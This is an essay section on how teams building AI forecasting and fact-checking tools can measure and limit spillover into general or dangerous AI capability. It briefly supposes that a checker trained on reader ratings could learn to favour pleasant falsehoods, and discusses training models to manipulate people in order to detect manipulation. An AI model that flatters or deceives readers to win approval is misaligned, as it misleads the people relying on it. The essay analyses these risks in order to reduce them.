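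A project that builds a forecasting scaffold can test for spillover without any training. It can run the same model with that scaffold and with a plain one, then compare the results on programming and research tasks. If the procedure for searching, estimating and averaging also helps the model fix software, other people will have a reason to copy it.

Despite its problems, the twin test is the only one of these methods that provides direct evidence of cause and effect. When the Cooperative AI Foundation funds studies of how cooperative abilities arise, it expects to support only work that aims at general conclusions about causes, such as which feature of an agent's training produces an ability. A mediation project could run the twin test with reaching agreements as the target task and manipulation as the dangerous one.

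### Closeness between research profiles

The twin test can't measure how useful the team's methods would be to another organisation. Companies often benefit from research that other companies pay for, so economists have studied a version of this question for decades, and they usually treat the benefit as a good thing. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimate that research by American firms brings society at least twice the return it brings the firm that paid for it.

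Their method assumes that a firm learns most from others that work on similar technology. To measure similarity, they list the share of each firm's patents in every technology class and compare the lists. The measure goes back to work by the economist Adam Jaffe in 1986. *Mapping Technology Space by Normalizing Patent Networks* (2015) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two lists:

closeness = Σpₖdₖ / (√Σpₖ² × √Σdₖ²)

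Here pₖ is the share of one organisation's work in category *k*, and dₖ is the other's share. The result is 1 if they divide their work in the same proportions and 0 if they have no category in common. A builder could apply the formula to staff time instead of patents:

| Category | Forecasting project | Screen-design project | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 50% | 0% | 40% |
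| Search and data | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| User interfaces | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Chips and pre-training | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Closeness to the developer | 0.82 | 0.27 | |

On these invented figures, the forecasting project's work is much closer to the developer's, but size matters too. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007), in an earlier working paper with the same title, measure the outside research available to a firm by multiplying every other firm's research by its closeness to that firm and adding the results. By that calculation, ten people on the forecasting project contribute 8.2 units to the developer's pool of outside research, while 40 people designing screens contribute 10.6. It seems unlikely that the second group would help the developer more, so it is risky to treat closeness as the share of work that someone else can use.

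The 2007 paper also explains why a tool builder can help a developer without competing with it. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all had similar patents. But IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, while Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors, and the two pairs competed little with each other. A charity that sells nothing could likewise do research very close to a frontier developer's.

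The result depends heavily on the categories. Suppose someone splits "training methods" into rewards for forecasts and rewards for maths and code, and the developer works only on the latter. The forecasting project's closeness drops from 0.82 to 0.25, even though nobody's work has changed. The Patent Office at least assigns every American patent to one of a few hundred classes (426 in the working paper). AI research has no comparable system that covers unpublished work, and frontier developers keep much of theirs secret. Even for patents, *The Superior Knowledge Proximity Measure for Patent Mapping* (2019) notes that researchers have no settled way to choose among the many available measures.

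Closeness also doesn't prove that one firm learned from another, since both may speed up because a new opportunity has appeared in their field. In AI, a better open model would help tool builders and frontier developers at the same time and make it look as if one were helping the other. Bloom and colleagues deal with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affect how much firms spend on research. AI tools have no obvious equivalent, since few projects have started or stopped for reasons unrelated to progress in the field.

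They also find that research by smaller firms brings society a lower return, because these firms tend to work in technological niches. This gives some reason to expect little spillover from a small, specialised project. But a high closeness score can also be a reason to expect little spillover, because a developer already working on nearly the same problem may soon have solved it anyway.

It isn't clear that anyone has used this method to estimate spillover between AI projects, though some research comes close. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) compares what universities and companies work on, while *Proximity Matters* (2024) studies AI collaborations but measures geographical distance. For now, the main reason for a builder to use the formula is that it requires writing down the two profiles. Their shared categories show which parts of the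 project a developer might want, and that is more useful to know than the score.

### Review questions, reviewers and stopping points

Some kinds of spillover are easier to notice by asking than by measuring. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a questionnaire for researchers who believe their work makes AI safer. Six of its questions concern the balance between safety and general capability. In simpler words, they ask:

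- How does the work improve safety more than general capability?
- How might it speed up general capability or bring catastrophic risks sooner?
- Does it make progress on tasks that ordinary capability researchers already study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, reasoning, planning, research or efficiency?
- Is the skill one that general cognitive ability strongly predicts in people?
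- Does it make AI safer only by way of other advances in AI?

The ministry's forecaster does badly on these. Prediction is among the general goals, and forecasting tasks are common in AI research. In people, forecasting skill probably goes with general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list better judgement for political leaders among the useful areas of safety research, and imagine systems that forecast world events better than any person. But they call the area tentative, and would think less of it if builders couldn't easily avoid advancing general capability.

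They add that no single answer settles whether a project is worthwhile. That is sensible, because a "yes" to the question about general goals would otherwise rule out nearly every epistemic tool. For example, a screen that displays someone else's forecasts and a new method for training forecasters both help with prediction, but the first is very unlikely to speed up AI research. The questions help most when a builder answers them separately for each thing the project will produce.

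The questionnaire's own worked example covers a set of text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had modified a widely used software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The completed questionnaire lists this as a contribution to general capability, but a minor one because other tools already offered similar speed-ups. Neither measuring the correlation between moral behaviour and general capability nor testing the trained agents would have revealed this contribution.

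The same paper's warning about learning from human feedback has held up better than one might expect. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training models on users' preferences could make them more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead. But developers were already training models on human feedback by then, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did not estimate how much the effect would matter.

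The obvious weakness is that researchers have a strong incentive to judge their own work leniently. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote the study with the text-based games, decided that its speed-up didn't count as helping with general goals. They may well have been right, but a team that has spent two years on a forecaster will find it easy to reason the same way about a larger speed-up.

Outside reviewers can help if they include someone who has recently trained frontier models and someone with no stake in the project. The most useful question for them is whether a frontier developer would want the project's output, for example whether it would pay for it, hire the person who made it, or assign its own staff to copy it. They can also estimate how soon the developer would have the same thing without the project. If a developer would want the work and is unlikely to have it within a year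 otherwise, the team should be much more careful about publishing it.

Asking a reviewer who works for a developer is risky because the reviewer learns about the method. The team could instead ask people who have left the industry, or describe what the method achieves without explaining how it works. But former employees' knowledge of a developer's plans soon goes out of date, and reviewers give vaguer answers when they don't know how the method works.

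The team should also agree in advance on what would make it stop or change course. A stopping point needs a measurement, a threshold, an action and a person outside the team who can confirm that the threshold has been passed. For example, the ministry's forecasters might promise to keep their weights and training method private if the project copy beats its twin by more than 2 points on general tasks or on predicting interventions. They could also promise a new outside review if a frontier developer offers to buy the work or hire the team.

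The team has to allow for noise when it sets the threshold. Suppose the average general gap has a typical error of 0.5 points. If the team stops any project with a measured gap above 0.5, it has about a 16% chance of stopping one that has no effect. If the threshold is 1.5 points, a project that really adds 1 point will get through about 84% of the time. A funder who worries more about missing a rare harmful method than about losing a good project should prefer the lower threshold, and pay for more runs when a project exceeds it.

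Stopping points also need to come before steps the team can't undo. The team can cancel a training run or take down a website, but it can't get back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The most important stopping point is therefore just before publication, when a team is usually most eager to go ahead.

### The ministry's forecaster under all four checks

Suppose a team of ten wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 automatically generated questions, a third of them about the effects of policies. The team plans to release the model, the questions and the pipeline that generates them. It has also run a twin test, with the results shown in the earlier table.

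The correlation check takes an afternoon. Given the figure of 0.68 from the ForecastBench leaderboard, the next general-purpose model will probably forecast better than the current one, so the team should first find out whether the ministry could simply use that model. If officials need a system that runs on their own computers with confidential hospital data, there is still a case for training a small one.

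In the twin test, the half-point general gain is too small to distinguish from luck. The 3-point gain in predicting interventions is harder to attribute to luck, which would typically shift the result by only 1 point if that test had 2,000 questions and the copies differed on 20% of them. This gain passes the 2-point threshold, so the team has to keep the weights and training method private for now.

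The research profiles give a closeness of 0.82 or 0.25, depending on the categories used, so the score is inconclusive. But the profiles show that the overlap with a frontier developer is in training methods and data, not in the ministry's screens, so the reviewers concentrate on the pipeline. They conclude that a developer would want it because it can produce new training tasks every day, and would probably build something similar within six months.

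The team could respond by retraining the model without the policy questions. If the gain on forecasting then dropped from 12 points to 11 and the gain on interventions from 3 to 0.5, the team would have removed most of the measured risk while barely weakening the forecasts of flu admissions, although officials would get less help in comparing their options. The team could then release the model and wait six months before publishing the pipeline. If the reviewers are right, developers would learn little from it by then.

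None of the four checks would detect a change in how much money or talent goes into AI. If the forecaster became famous and investors funded ten imitators, every test result would stay the same. Reviewers can ask about publicity, but they can't measure its effect in advance.

The checks also can't show what people will do with the finished tool. The team could add a test of whether its model predicts which AI experiments will succeed, a skill that would be useful to an AI developer. But the test wouldn't show whether any developer will use the forecaster to choose experiments or time its next release, because nobody has made those decisions yet. Staff might also leave for a frontier developer two years later and take with them what they learned from failed training runs, and the checks can't predict that either.

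A method that produces general gains only at a much larger scale could also pass every check. The twin test would show no such gain in a small model, and reviewers might see nothing a developer would want. These methods are rare but could account for most of the expected harm, and there may be no evidence about them until someone with far more computing power tries them.

Finally, each check covers only one project. A hundred teams could each publish after finding a general gain too small to measure, and a developer could then get a larger gain by combining their questions, rewards and search methods in a single training run. To detect this, someone would have to keep a shared record of what all the projects release and test the combination.

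## Which kinds of project carry the least risk

A team that hasn't yet chosen a project can avoid much of the spillover by choosing well. The table lists eleven kinds of project, roughly from least to most risky, and rates how much each could speed up AI in general and how much it could strengthen a dangerous capability. The ratings assume the project succeeds and the team publishes everything it makes. "Judgement" in the last column means the rating rests on an argument, not a measurement.

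| Kind of project | General acceleration | Dangerous capability | Reasons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption work with institutions | Very low | Very low | Changes who uses a tool, not what a model can do. The exception is an AI company that uses the tool to choose experiments. | Judgement |
| Interfaces and source tracing | Very low | Very low | Leaves the model unchanged. Seeing where a claim came from gives little help with planning or manipulation. | Judgement |
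| Verification and structured transparency | Low | Low | Answers a narrow question, such as whether someone kept an agreement. | Judgement |
| Fact checking on existing models | Low | Low | Others can copy only the procedure, and developers already build search agents. Checking a claim doesn't involve choosing between actions. | Evidence that it works without training; judgement on the rest |
| Training a more truthful model | Medium | Low to medium | A model that judges answers well can help train other models. If readers' approval is the reward, it also learns what convinces them. | Evidence from maths on judges; judgement on persuasion |
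| Negotiation aids | Low | Medium | Far from core AI research, but knowing what people would settle for helps someone exploit them. | Judgement |
| Forecasting benchmarks | Medium | Low | The questions can double as training tasks. Most don't ask about the effects of the user's own actions. | Evidence that researchers train on such questions; judgement on the size of the effect |
| Curated datasets | Medium | Low to high | Anyone can train on them, for years. The danger depends on what they contain. | Evidence of reuse, from WebGPT; judgement on the size of the effect |
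| Forecasting models trained by reinforcement learning | Medium | Medium | Training improves calibration on other subjects, and developers could scale up the method. Forecasts are also one part of a planner. | Evidence from small models on calibration; judgement on planning |
| Persuasion | Low | High | Strengthens the skill a manipulator needs, but probably does little for coding or research. | Evidence on persuasion; judgement on coding and research |
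| Conditional policy planning | Medium | High | Predicts what each action would cause, which is what a planner most needs. | Judgement |

A project's risk depends on its subject as well as its kind. In its note on international AI projects, Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because automating it could make AI progress extremely fast. A forecaster trained to predict the results of AI experiments would therefore belong at the bottom of the table, even though it is an epistemic tool.

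### Work that leaves the model unchanged

Adoption work can achieve a lot without improving any model. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, anyone has been able to connect an AI system that proposes notes.

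*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Community Notes team admits AI writers. A new writer has to pass three checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must link to working web pages, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and a small language model must predict that readers will find enough of them relevant and free of opinion. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on how people rate its notes. It can submit 50 notes a day if the share rated helpful exceeds the share rated unhelpful by 10 percentage points, and 500 if the gap is 20 points.

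Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI combined, rose 86% in the year after the launch. People still decide which notes appear, and the team has opened the interface to the public and published the scoring code and the ratings.

Source tracing also works with existing models. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that breaks a document into claims, follows each claim's citations back to the original data and scores the sources along the way. Someone who reads that early vaccination halved flu admissions could open a tree of sources and find that six articles rely on one small study. The tool would also detect groups of sources that only cite one another.

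Forethought thinks the main obstacles for several related tools are social, such as whether people will use them and trust the right ones. Cost is sometimes a problem too. Software that flagged misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads might process 3 million tokens (fragments of words) per hour of reading, which would cost between one dollar and several hundred per hour. To reduce that cost, a team should start with texts that many people read, so that one check serves thousands of readers. It should leave the search for cheaper ways to run language models to others, because such methods would help every AI developer.

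Verification tools can be similarly narrow. 80,000 Hours hopes that structured transparency, the tightly controlled sharing of information, will let rivals detect specific threats without invading privacy as ordinary surveillance does. In the river dispute, software could read both farms' water meters and report only whether each had kept to its limit, so neither farm would learn what the other was growing. Checking the meters takes much less skill than mediating between the farms, and it gives neither side a way to influence the other.

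Verifying an agreement between AI companies could be riskier, because a model that inspects a company's training code for violations has to understand AI research. Builders should prefer a simpler measurement, such as electricity use, where it would reveal the violation.

### Fact checking with and without training

80,000 Hours says fact-checking tools "seem much safer to build" than tools that use strategic planning or persuasion. It gives no evidence, and the claim covers two quite different kinds of work. A team can build a checker around an existing model, or it can train a model to be better at finding and reporting the truth.

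*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a checker built around existing models and connected to Community Notes. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The checker wrote no note for 29% of posts because readers probably wouldn't find them misleading, and for another 7% because it had too little evidence. Other software checked the notes' links, length and tone.

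Over three months, the checker published 1,614 notes. People rated them higher on average than human notes on the same posts, by about 10 percentage points among raters in the political centre and by less among those with stronger views, especially on the right. Critics were more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because the checker had taken a joke literally. Only 13% of its notes got enough support to appear publicly, compared with 18% of human notes, partly because AI writers had to wait until users flagged a post.

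Li and Bakker released the whole pipeline, including the prompts. A frontier developer could copy the steps, but would probably learn little from them, since it already builds agents that search and write. The project shows that people can build a useful fact checker without training a model.

The largest AI writer on X, the Community Writer, does involve training. The Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, built the writer. In June 2026, the writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. It uses the ordinary Grok 4.20 alongside CN Grok, a version with extra post-training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues report how people rated the notes, but they don't report testing whether the training changed Grok's other abilities.

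The team released the Community Writer's code and prompts under an open licence but doesn't list CN Grok among the released components. Withholding CN Grok prevents less spillover than it would if a charity had developed it, because SpaceXAI is itself a frontier developer. If the company learned from the training how to make models better at research or judgement, it can use that knowledge in its next general model without publishing anything.

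Some of the Community Writer's most useful parts are very simple. One is a small neural network that predicts which posts will get a helpful note. It discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed, yet keeps about three quarters of those for which people wrote a helpful note. Another uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to withdraw notes that early raters dislike. These parts save volunteers time and are of almost no use for general AI.

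The claim that fact checking is safer than strategic planning looks sound for a checker like Li and Bakker's. A planner has to predict the outcome of each possible action and choose one, while a checker compares a statement with the evidence for it. The checker's search skills would be useful to a planner, but the models it uses already had them.

Fact checking overlaps more with persuasion. Two studies that Miller and colleagues cite found that attaching a note reduced reposts of misleading posts by 46% and 62%, so a good note changes what people do. CN Grok learned from what people had previously found helpful, and a pleasant falsehood could earn better ratings than an unwelcome fact. Miller and colleagues also cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it appeared before X allowed AI to write notes, so it doesn't cover AI writers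 trained to earn good ratings.

The format of the notes makes manipulation harder. Li and Bakker's notes averaged 36 words, far fewer than the AI persuaders used in each message, and readers can open their sources. People with opposing views also have to approve a note before it spreads. A chatbot that used the same skills in a long private conversation would have none of these limits.

A team could reward its checker for matching established facts instead of pleasing readers. That would teach the model less about persuasion but make it a better general judge of answers, which frontier developers want for training other models. The team may also have little need for this training, since truthfulness scores tend to rise with general capability. The claim that fact checking is safe is convincing for tools built on existing models, but much less so for new training methods.

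### Durable work and low spillover

The safest technical work tends to go out of date fastest. AI researchers call it the "bitter lesson" that methods using large amounts of computation usually overtake methods that build in human knowledge. The ministry's forecasting scaffold builds in human knowledge through its fixed order of steps. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden expects future forecasters to do without such steps and decide for themselves when to look up past frequencies.

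Something similar has already happened in the Community Writer. Grok 4.20 needs a detailed prompt that explains how to judge a post and what makes a good note. CN Grok gets a short prompt because it learned most of this in training.

This is why Finnveden favours neglected work that uses computing power. In its article on automated research, Forethought also suggests designing self-play loops, in which a model improves by practising against itself, for tasks where more computation should bring it closer to the truth. Forethought sees some chance that the right loop could improve models a lot before they can invent it themselves. If so, publishing the loop would give a method that frontier models couldn't yet invent to their developers, who have far more computing power to run it than any ministry.

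Finnveden's main criteria for choosing projects don't include the risk of speeding up dangerous AI. He passes over synthetic-data pre-training mainly because he expects others to do it, and mentions only in a footnote that advancing it might do more harm than good. A builder who follows his advice therefore needs to check separately who else would use the result.

Datasets are a partial compromise, because their risk depends on what they contain. Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements about which decisions are wise. Such a dataset would stay useful as models change and wouldn't obviously help anyone build AI. Forethought also suggests recording researchers' internal discussions as a way to help automate their kind of research. If those researchers worked on AI, the recordings could help to automate AI research.

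A team can also accept that its scaffold will go out of date. Adapting it to new models might take two engineers three months each per year. A ministry may accept that work for a tool that barely helps frontier developers. Short-lived tools can also have lasting effects. Finnveden points out that an early forecasting tool could show officials what is coming and prompt them to invest, even if its methods don't work on later models, and that its builders keep their skills.

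Durability and low spillover mostly don't conflict outside technical work. Finnveden considers rules and institutions for trusting AI as important as better tools. One of his examples is an independent organisation that reports what share of an AI system's statements are clearly false, and whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. Another is a non-partisan government agency that reviews the AI advice given to other departments. Institutions like these need years to earn a reputation, but they don't lose it when a new model comes out. They also teach developers very little about making models more capable, though a public truthfulness score would give developers a target to train towards.

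### Promoting a whole approach to AI

Some projects try to change how people build AI in general, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call promoting a paradigm. Their example is favouring agents made of a language model and a scaffold over agents trained as a single system, because people can see more of what a scaffolded agent is doing. They warn that pushing some paradigms forward might affect overall AI progress more than building an application would.

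Applications seem less risky than new paradigms, which are foundations that other developers build on. A better AI mediator for river disputes helps people who settle disputes, while a better way of building agents helps anyone who wants an agent. Bengio's Scientist AI is a paradigm, since he hopes that others will build on it. An application can also turn into a paradigm. Web browsing, for example, was a feature of WebGPT and is now a normal part of AI agents.

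A safer paradigm can be worth promoting even if it speeds up AI. Suppose again that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A paradigm that brought powerful AI forward by a month would then raise that chance by about 0.17 points. If the paradigm's safety also lowered the chance from 10% to 9%, the reduction would be about six times as large as the increase.

But a small project may not be able to deliver that benefit. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that which paradigm wins may be partly inevitable, and that companies with far more money often develop it. Developers could also take the useful part of a new paradigm and leave out the part that makes it safe, for example by adopting Scientist AI's better predictions without the code that limits their use. Anyone promoting a paradigm should therefore ask whether its safety and usefulness come from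 the same feature, because if developers can easily separate them, the project may speed up AI without making it safer.

### What to publish and what to keep private

A team can also reduce the risk of a project it has already chosen, but most ways of doing so make the tool harder to trust. Forethought worries about trust lock-in, in which people come to rely on an untrustworthy tool that keeps recommending itself. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools work, which is harder when a team hides its methods to prevent spillover.

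The team could keep its training tasks private. If the ministry's forecasters publish their results but not their 50,000 questions, nobody else can train on them. The questions also remain useful for testing, because later models won't have seen the answers. But outsiders can't check whether the questions are biased or give away their own answers. An auditor could make up for some of this by examining a random sample, though the public would still have to trust the auditor. If 2% of the questions gave away their answers, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time.

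Another option is to release the tool but not the means of training it. The Community Writer is close to this, since anyone can read its code and prompts, but these aren't enough to repeat the training of CN Grok. Readers can therefore only partly learn why it selects one note over another. This approach also works badly for tools that score answers, such as FuturixAI's judge, because they can be used to train other models.

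Withholding the trained model makes the most sense in research on persuasion. Finnveden describes Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people in experiments, see what techniques they use and learn to detect those techniques. A team that did this could publish the warning signs while keeping the persuasive model and its training data private. Other researchers would then find it harder to confirm the warning signs, so the team would need to let a few outside researchers repeat the experiment under supervision.

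Using a model behind the frontier limits what someone could do by misusing the finished tool. Li and Bakker's results with GPT-5-mini suggest that the quality of fact checking may drop only slightly. An older open model can make a project more transparent, because outsiders can run it. But it may forecast worse, and officials might then prefer a company's newer, less transparent system. Using an older model also doesn't stop a frontier developer from applying a published training method to a larger model.

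Limiting how many forecasts each user can get can slow a planning program much more than a ministry. Comparing the ministry's three winter plans takes nine probabilities, one for each outcome under each plan. A program that searched 10,000 plans with three outcomes each would need 30,000. If the provider allowed 50 forecasts a day, the ministry would finish on the first day and the program would take 600 days. Users could get round the limit by opening more accounts, so the provider would have to check who they were. X, for instance, requires a verified email address and phone number for each AI writer.

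Strict limits also make it hard for researchers to test the tool on thousands of questions, and their tests are one of the best reasons to trust it. If only a few institutions have access, everyone else may suspect that the tool serves those institutions. A provider could partly address these concerns by giving everyone a small quota and independent testers a larger one.

X prohibits people from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model. This keeps the content more open than shutting people out would, but violations are hard to detect. The ban also does little to limit spillover within SpaceXAI, which used Community Notes data to train its own version of Grok.

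A team that keeps its methods private may lose academic credit, and funders may expect it to publish. Forethought suggests that governments could promise in advance to pay for access to AI with certain helpful abilities. Such a payment would reward the builders of a working AI forecaster even if they never released the training method.

Secrecy reduces trust less when users can check the results themselves. The ministry can measure its forecaster's calibration without knowing how the team trained it. Many disputed facts are never settled as clearly as forecasts are, so people need to see how a fact checker reached its verdict. A team that builds its checker on an existing model has little reason to hide anything. Conditional policy planning is the hardest case. The ministry sees the outcome only of the policy it chose, so a good record is difficult to establish, and publishing the method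 could help people build AI planners. A team that goes ahead with such a tool should probably restrict its use, keep the training method private and let independent auditors examine the tool and the method.
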